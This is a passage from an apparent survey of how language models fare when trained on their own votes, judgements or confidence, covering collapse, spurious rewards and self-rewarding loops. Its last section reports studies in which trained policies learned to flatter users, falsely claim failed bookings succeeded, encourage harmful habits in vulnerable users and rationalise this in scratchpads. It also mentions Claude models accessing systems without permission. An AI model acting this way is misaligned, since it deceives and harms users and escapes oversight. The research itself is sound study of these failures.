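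The assumption cannot have held throughout TTRL's most successful runs either. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, another set of contest problems, the accuracy of single responses ended more than 20 points above that of the original majority vote. That would have been impossible if the same answers had always won, so some wrong majorities must have lost their lead, probably because training on some problems changed the model's answers to others.

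### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues tested how long the gains last by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with rewards based either on the true answers or on a vote among eight responses. On three sets of contest problems, training with votes at first matched training with true answers and sometimes beat it. Test accuracy then fell while the reward from voting kept rising, the same divergence that Gao and colleagues had seen with reward models.

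Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five intrinsic rewards changed when training collapsed but rarely prevented it. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Votes over more responses are more reliable, but they made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data.

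Each type of reward failed in a different way. One method rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short answers. Rewards based on the average entropy or average log-probability per token do not favour short responses like this, but repeated text is easy to predict, so policies raised these rewards by repeating themselves. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

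He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using average log-probability as the reward, and compared the model's most likely response before and after training. Training changed whether the answer was correct on only three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or wrong.

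Models also differed in how long they trained before collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning stayed stable. He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. In a comparison of seven models, this method ranked them well and used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training needed. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards agree with those that true answers would give, so detecting it by this definition requires true answers, although they describe the method as needing none.

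### Why a few problems are safer than many

Training on a small set of problems largely avoided collapse. He et al. drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from the same collection and trained on each for 600 steps. Training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 remained stable and improved scores on AIME 2024. This result supports TTRL's approach of using these rewards on a small set of target questions.

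Their explanation is that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much in its other behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

Training a model on wrong answers can still improve its performance on other problems. The team selected 32 problems for which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was still wrong for all 32, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. In a smaller test, they trained separately on six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. Answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

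A likely reason is that the policy generally gives its most likely answer more often, which improves its accuracy on any problem where that answer is already right. However, the two unseen problems were favourable cases, because they were the same two that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right when it trained on them directly.

Memorisation does not explain why large sets should make a policy collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems interact because they share the network's parameters. In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the policy's leaning on problem $i$ is

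$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The policy gives the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(z_i)$. The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ shifts every problem in the same direction, as a general preference for a certain number or format might. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the problems share this shift. With three responses per vote, the average push on a single problem is $F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which always favours the answer that is already ahead. Training on all the problems together gives

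$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately and gets weaker as problems are added, because each one receives only $1/N$ of the training. The second term moves all problems together and does not weaken.

If half the problems lean each way, the average push is zero. Random sampling upsets this balance slightly, and the imbalance grows as long as the problems are undecided, meaning that the leading answer has less than about 79% of the probability. Once the problems are more decided than that, they resist a common push. With more problems, each takes longer to reach that point, so the imbalance has longer to grow. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems:

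$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is how strongly each problem leans at the start, and $F^\star$ is the push at the edge of the undecided range. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and leading answers at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Each problem settled on its own favoured answer below this threshold, and accuracy stayed near 80%. With more problems, they all ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%.

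Ding then trained small Transformers by majority vote to pick which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One network was designed so that any shift common to all inputs cancels out, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, the network collapsed in some runs, and with a strong enough shift almost every run failed. An ordinary network collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or when its initial predictions were less confident.

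These experiments make a good case that shared parameters can cause collapse, but the theory does not yet predict it reliably. Forecasts based on the untrained networks matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting where the theory put almost no problems in the undecided range, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced over the batch. The bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow a pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is unknown whether this mechanism caused the collapses that He and colleagues saw.

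### Improvement from random rewards

A rise in test scores does not prove that the policy learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward given to | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The majority answer, fixed before training | 27.1 |
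| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Responses chosen at random, half of them | 21.4 |
| Any response with an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting produced a gain of 27.1 points, less than six points more than random rewards did. Without that comparison, the gain would look like strong evidence for voting.

Other models rarely benefited from useless rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models often didn't improve or got worse. Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains on the Qwen models but often none on the others. The lack of gains on other models conflicts with Zuo and colleagues' 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, so the result may depend on the training setup as well as the model.

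Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math had before training. It often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without, and even useless rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. A later version of the paper attributes this increase to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Under a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a token at 0.01 cannot rise above 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards are random.

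Other researchers dispute that explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to test problems in Qwen's original training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without such leaks. They also find that lowering a policy's entropy is not enough to improve it, which is evidence against treating confidence as a goal in its own right.

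Leaked problems cannot fully explain why random rewards improve scores. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and trained two saved versions of OLMo 2, taken from different points in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. The earlier version gained 2.9 points on average. The later one, which had just begun training on selected, task-focused text, gained 13.7, although individual runs varied widely. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The random rewards contained no information about correct answers, so they must have brought out an ability the model already had.

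The same could be true of He and colleagues' gains from 32 wrongly answered problems. A run with random rewards on the same problems would help show whether the votes contributed anything. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families. Recent test problems are also useful. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, rewards based on true answers clearly outperformed every other reward.

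### Checks from outside the model

Some methods generate their own problems as well as their own rewards. In R-Zero, one model proposes problems and another solves them. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the difficulty close to the solver's current level. But the solver's reward comes from a majority vote, which is least reliable when the solver is undecided.

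Absolute Zero also generates its own tasks, without human-written problems or solutions, but it runs code to produce the reference solutions and test the policy's answers. A program's output does not depend on the policy's confidence, so the policy cannot earn a reward by repeating a popular mistake. Proof checkers such as Lean have the same advantage. Lean can check a proof written in its formal language in seconds, even though finding the proof may have taken years. For integrals, a program can compare a proposed solution with numerical values at sampled points. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside checks to majority voting, so that the most common answer can lose if it is wrong.

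These rewards are limited to tasks for which someone can write the check, and a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong.

He and colleagues also tested a case between confidence and an outside check, in which the policy verifies its own answers. They used a number puzzle called Countdown, where a player given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46 could answer 25 + 3 × 7. Finding the expression takes some search, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. After the policy wrote an expression, they prompted it separately to judge whether the expression used each number once and reached the target, and they used its judgment as the reward.

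With Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy learned to produce expressions that the verifier wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

The policy verified its own answers, so this test is not independent of the model, as a compiler or proof checker would be. It worked because the model could check these answers more easily than find them, and it also depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just above 60% to more than 80%.

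## Repeated rounds in which a model judges and trains itself

In the Countdown experiment, a policy improved by checking its own answers to puzzles with a clear rule for success. A self-rewarding loop extends this to open-ended requests. The model answers a set of prompts, grades its answers against written criteria and trains on the grades, and the new version repeats the process. The judge therefore changes along with the policy every round. A better judge improves the next round's training data, but the loop has no way to correct a judge that gets worse.

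### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes the best-known loop of this kind, built by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 grading examples. A model wrote the scores and justifications in these examples, and the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

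In each round of the main runs, a separate, fixed language model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The team averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, dropped ties and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO. A further test showed that the policy could write the prompts too.

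| | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Most of the judge's skill came from human data. Training on the grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three percentage points. These rounds included no grading examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because the model became better at following instructions in general.

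The gain in win rate is also hard to interpret, because the answers more than doubled in length and the win rates are not adjusted for length. Blind human comparisons on 50 instructions gave the same ranking of the versions, but the raters were the researchers themselves. After self-training, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The team expected the gains to level off eventually, but two rounds were too few to show when.

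### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for four rounds, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to test whether training the judge would sustain the improvement. The policy wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each one 11 times. The same model then acted as a meta-judge, reading two judgements of the same answer and picking the one it considered more accurate. These choices became preference pairs for training the judge. To keep answers from getting longer, the method used the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred response and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the rejected response.

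The comparison run used the same length control but did not train the judge. Both runs began at a win rate of 25.5%, after fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples.

| Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Without judge training | With judge training |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The run without judge training nearly stopped improving in the fourth round. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, a change within the margin of error. The run with judge training was still improving when the experiment ended.

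However, the team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had become badly biased. At first, it chose the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time, and one round later it did so 98% of the time. When two judgements gave equal scores, how often it chose the first one shown rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

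It is also unclear how much the judge improved. By the fourth round, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of a fixed set of answer pairs, compared with 53.0% for the untrained one. With only 170 pairs, chance could explain the difference. On pairs that each judge selected itself, the trained judge led by almost seven points in the second round but by less than 0.1 points in the fourth.

Neither loop improved performance in mathematics much. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

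### Why such a loop could work

A model can improve by grading itself only if its grades separate its good answers from its bad ones. People who expect the grades to do this usually argue that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes less work than solving it, and many people can recognise a good essay that they couldn't write.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this argument into a quantity they could measure, the generation–verification gap. It is the increase in average quality when the model's answers are filtered or reweighted by a judge's scores:

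$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that answers, $g$ is the judge, $\hat u_g$ is the judge's score, $w$ turns a score into a weight, and $J$ is the true average quality. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers the judge accepts and 0 for the rest. If a share $p$ of answers is correct and the judge accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

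$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p$$

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are then correct, compared with half of all answers, so the gap is about 17 points. A judge that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, however strict it is. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, the gap is negative and training on its choices makes the model worse.

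Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics, the smallest models usually had no useful gap. In larger models, judges that reasoned before scoring usually closed part of the distance to perfect accuracy, and they closed a larger part in models pretrained with more compute. Stronger judges produced larger gaps when the answering model was held fixed, while stronger answering models produced smaller gaps for a fixed judge because their mistakes were harder to spot.

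The sudoku results show that a task can be easy to check in principle but hard for a particular model to check. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering by its own judgement added 17 points. Smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model tested, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training. However, the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests, whereas a self-training judge has to reject wrong answers that it produced itself and may rate as correct.

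A judge's errors limit how much a model can gain from selection, even when the judge is useful. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose the answer it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved half the gain of a perfect judge. The simulation keeps this correlation fixed, but in training it can fall as the policy learns to produce answers the judge overrates, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

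### Self-preference and shared mistakes

Models tend to rate their own text highly. In Song and colleagues' tests of scoring from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models favour their own outputs when repeatedly revising them.

If a judge adds the same bonus to everything the model writes, the ranking within a self-rewarding loop does not change, because all the answers come from one model. The bonus matters when the judge compares the model's text with someone else's, or when high scores crowd together at the top of the scale. Small models' scores crowd together this way even before training. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Yuan and colleagues' method to Mistral-7B, and about 80% of the model's answers scored 4 out of 5. If scores were independent, four answers to the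 same prompt would all score 4 about 41% of the time, and the prompt would yield no preference pair.

Xu and colleagues asked the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score, then treated the first as preferred without judging either. They raised the lower score from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, which made the answers in each pair harder to tell apart. This method removes the weak judge but assumes that the model can deliberately write a better or worse answer.

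A preference for text that is typical of the model does more damage than a flat bonus, because it changes the ranking. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which the reward is the log-probability the current policy gives an answer. Putting this reward into the exact solution from the first section, with the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

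With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In one round, answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11%. This is the sharpening described in the previous section. Despite its title, the paper analyzes a different reward from the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used.

Mistakes that a model makes both when answering and when judging are harder to remove than generous scoring. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may recommend the drug when answering and approve that recommendation when judging. The survey describes a related blind spot, in which models correct an error when a user presents it but miss the same error in their own output.

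Updating a model's knowledge does not necessarily change how it judges answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but judged both the old and new answers correct. Such a judge would not penalise the outdated answer if it came from another model or an older part of the dataset.

A developer could train the policy and judge to agree more often, but they may agree because both make the same error. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent across related questions, and recommend adding a loss based on outside data or rewards to rule out trivial solutions.

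### Loss of variety

Repeated selection also makes a model's answers less varied. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers to GSM8K problems that each model had generated and accepted itself. The gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all the model's answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size.

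They tracked variety with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Over the rounds, pass@$k$ rose when $k$ was small and fell when $k$ was large. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 10%. It averages 35% on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts it solves both problems nearly every time. If self-training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, and that answer is wrong for the second, the model solves the first every time and the second never. Single-attempt accuracy rises to 50%, but pass@32 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Later rounds cannot select the correct answer to the second problem because the model no longer writes it.

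Some early gains also had little to do with better reasoning. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap predicted, because the models had learned to put their answers in the format the test required.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model's outputs can transmit traits that no reader would notice in them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain sequences and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. A misaligned model also passed harmful tendencies to a copy in the same way.

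The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs then differ by roughly $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the rates at which the outputs change with each weight. If a student at the starting point takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$, and therefore

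$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. The argument covers only one small step, so it does not predict how strongly a trait transfers over a full training run.

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, each version is trained from the previous one, so it already has its predecessor's traits. Subliminal learning matters more when a developer discards a faulty version, returns to the original model and retrains it on the faulty version's filtered answers. Both models then share a starting point, and this is when filtering is least likely to keep out the faulty version's traits. Cloud and colleagues did not test a self-rewarding loop, so this risk is an inference from their results.

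### Model collapse across generations

Model collapse is a different process that occurs when developers train each new model on text sampled from the previous one. It requires no judge or reward. Rare kinds of text may be missing from a sample by chance, so the next model cannot learn them. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every generation, quality declined only slightly.

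Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that much depends on whether new data replace the old data or are added to them. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from $n$ samples and then generates the next $n$ samples around its estimate. The samples have variance $\sigma^2$. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh error, so after $k$ generations the error has variance $k\sigma^2/n$. If the batches accumulate, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, and the variance is

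$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its original value if new data replace the old, and about 1.6 times if new data are added to the old. Adding to the original human data can therefore prevent this kind of collapse, although the training set keeps growing.

Accumulating data across rounds does not correct a biased judge, because the bias is in the same direction every round. Selection can also help where plain resampling would not. Song and colleagues cite work in which a reliable verifier prevented collapse. Results for plain resampling therefore do not establish what will happen with selection, or vice versa.

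### Collapse even when the reward is sound

Repeated training can be unstable even with a good outside check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems. The reward was 1 if the code passed its tests and 0 if not, so no model judged the answers. The basic algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes sampled responses more likely in proportion to their reward.

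In one long run, which was not repeated, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The main experiment used ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps and repeated most conditions five times.

| Average success rate after ten blocks | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE, adjusting the next block after a decline | 9.5% | 13.8% |
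| REINFORCE, stopping each block near its expected peak | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |

The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0%, so on average it was no better after training with any of these methods. GRPO with early stopping beat GRPO alone in two of three runs, but in the third its score fell to zero in the last block.

In a separate test, a KL penalty did not prevent collapse either. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each new block close to the damaged one left by the previous block. Restarting from a saved version made more difference. After 20 further steps, the version saved at step 50 reached 81%, while the one saved at step 150 ended at zero.

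With either algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of about 17 points between its peak in a block and the end of that block. Some of that loss may be an artefact, since the highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even if nothing has changed. This bias does not affect the low final scores. The results come mainly from one model family and one kind of task, though a single Gemma run showed the same pattern.

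### Building hard answers from easier ones

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, also trained weights, but changed where the labels came from. A model solves the parts of a problem, a rule combines the partial answers into a label for the whole, and the model trains to give that answer directly. The next round uses harder problems. The combined label will be more accurate than the model's own attempt at the whole problem if

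$$\epsilon + \xi < \rho_{\text{direct}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that at least one part is wrong, $\xi$ is the chance that the rule gives a wrong answer even from correct parts, and $\rho_{\text{direct}}$ is the model's error rate when it answers directly.

In a navigation task, small Transformers learned to find routes through one room and then through as many as 13. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on the larger grids, while one that began at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. If errors were independent, the first model would get all 13 rooms right 92% of the time and the second 5%, so a modest weakness in a basic skill can make most of the labels for longer problems wrong.

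In the addition task, the rule joined the sums of separate blocks of digits. This works for 1133 + 2244, where 33 and 77 make 3377. It fails for 1160 + 2245, where 33 and 105 make 33105 instead of 3405. Accuracy rose at first, then declined until Shin and colleagues filtered out sums that required carrying a digit between blocks. In a third task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, filtering removed wrong labels but left no examples with runs longer than those in their parts. Accuracy on runs at least three symbols longer was close to zero.

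The method also worked on more realistic tasks. Qwen3.5-2B learned to combine text-processing commands into longer programs, and after three rounds it solved 88% of test programs made from commands it had practised combining. It solved 46% of programs made from commands it knew individually but had never combined in training. Training on its direct attempts at whole programs achieved little. On questions requiring several facts, combined labels helped models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, although only 45% of the smallest model's first-round labels were correct.

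Imperfect labels could still prepare a model for reinforcement learning. On chains of five text operations, a model trained with ordinary GRPO never sampled a correct answer, so it never received a reward. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily under the same algorithm. In all these experiments, the researchers specified how to divide each problem and supplied the rule for combining the parts. For an essay or a medical question, finding a reliable rule may be the difficult part.

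### Rewriting instructions instead of weights

Some systems described as self-improving leave the model itself unchanged. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models rewrote only their system prompts, the standing instructions they read before a conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with itself, and then either saved it or ended the process. In each run, the model was told to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. There were three runs for each combination of model and instruction, 54 in total, normally with a limit of 20 rewrites each.

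Both Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, chose to stop in every run, Opus usually after one to three rewrites. GPT-4o chose to stop in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov manually extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rewrites, and the model kept adding material such as frameworks for calming crises. The model generally mattered more than the instruction it received. References to honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even after many rewrites.

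These counts measure when a model stops, not whether its final prompt is better, and the stated values are words in a prompt rather than observed behaviour. The exact rates are also uncertain because each condition had three runs. The weights never changed, so the experiment does not test for sharpening, collapse or the transmission of traits through training.

### One piece of outside feedback per task

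A self-training loop can use a limited amount of human feedback. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that completes a stream of tasks and receives one evaluation of each result. Training on that single attempt teaches the model little about what might have worked better. In the paper's method, self-rewarded exploration, the model later makes more attempts in saved copies of the task's files. It scores these attempts without further user feedback, using a rubric it writes from the original attempt and the user's feedback on it, and updates its weights with a GRPO-style method.

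The update leaves out the user's own score because the user and the model may score on different scales. Suppose the user gives the original attempt 0.4 and would have given three new ones 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but the model scores everything 0.3 higher. Combining the user's score for the original with the model's scores for the new attempts gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The original is then 0.3 below the average, although on the user's scale it would be only 0.075 below. If the model scores every attempt in the group, a constant bonus cancels out because it raises each score and the average equally.

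The team built 3,800 training tasks and 400 test tasks in office work and AI research, and trained Gemma4-E4B-IT and Qwen3.5-9B. Self-rewarded exploration improved performance more than learning from the single attempts, even when both used the same amount of computation. It also beat methods that store past experience without changing the weights. The gains carried over to unseen tasks in both fields, and the models kept their general abilities. Basing the rubric on outside information from the user's feedback reduced mistakes in choosing between attempts.

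One evaluation per task still adds up to 1,800 evaluations in AI research and 2,000 in office work. The user was also a language model with a hidden rubric, and it returned a score and written comments every time. Tan and colleagues call this an idealised simplification, and they also tested imperfect feedback. Real users often give no feedback, and those who do may comment only on the most obvious fault.

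## Manipulation and cheating learned from automated rewards

Users can judge only what an assistant shows them, so a reward based on their approval can favour an assistant that hides a failure or tells them what they want to hear. The faults described so far, such as padding an answer to satisfy a rubric judge, mostly make answers worse, but some trained policies have deceived users, encouraged them to harm themselves, or cheated on tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

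### Learning what pleases a simulated user

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a policy learns when simulated users' approval is its only reward. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had behaved almost entirely safely beforehand. In most settings, the same model also played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as in direct RLAIF.

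The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both sets with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of a preference pair. They then used the updated model to generate the next round of conversations.

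Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users asked about politics, the policy learned to agree with their views, even extreme ones. When they described a temptation such as gambling or drinking, it learned to encourage them to give in. In a third setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. Users gave low ratings to honest reports of the failure, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

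Williams and colleagues deliberately made some of these outcomes likely. The booking tool always failed, and in a fourth setting, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The researchers wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from this kind of training, not to estimate how often it does.

### Targeting the few who can be swayed

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The team then made only a minority of users vulnerable in the conversations about temptations. The assistant could read a short background on each user, similar to a commercial chatbot's stored memory. Some backgrounds implied that the user was gullible or dependent on the assistant, and only those users rewarded the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when they made up 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits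 while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can give a small group of users a large influence. If a developer ranks all conversations together and uses the top sixteenth (6.25%) as positive examples, 2% of users could supply up to 32% of those examples.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even for policies trained entirely on vulnerable users. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model, because the benchmark questions lacked the cues it had learned to respond to. Sampling real conversations would help only somewhat, because a random sample of 100 would include two vulnerable users on average and none 13% of the time.

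Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, which made the problem harder to notice. They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each update. They tested filters that used a general instruction, a written constitution, or a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

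In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the policy instead discouraged users from booking, which was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. In the conversations about temptations and politics, the judge caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

Reading the policy's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained policy a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, which they call motivated reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) uses the same term for one of the problems behind incidents in which Claude models accessed real computer systems without permission during security tests. The two cases may have different causes.

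The experiments involved no real users, but Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators on factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten conversation steps, but this was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. The results therefore provide little evidence about rewards for long conversations.

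### The flattering GPT-4o update

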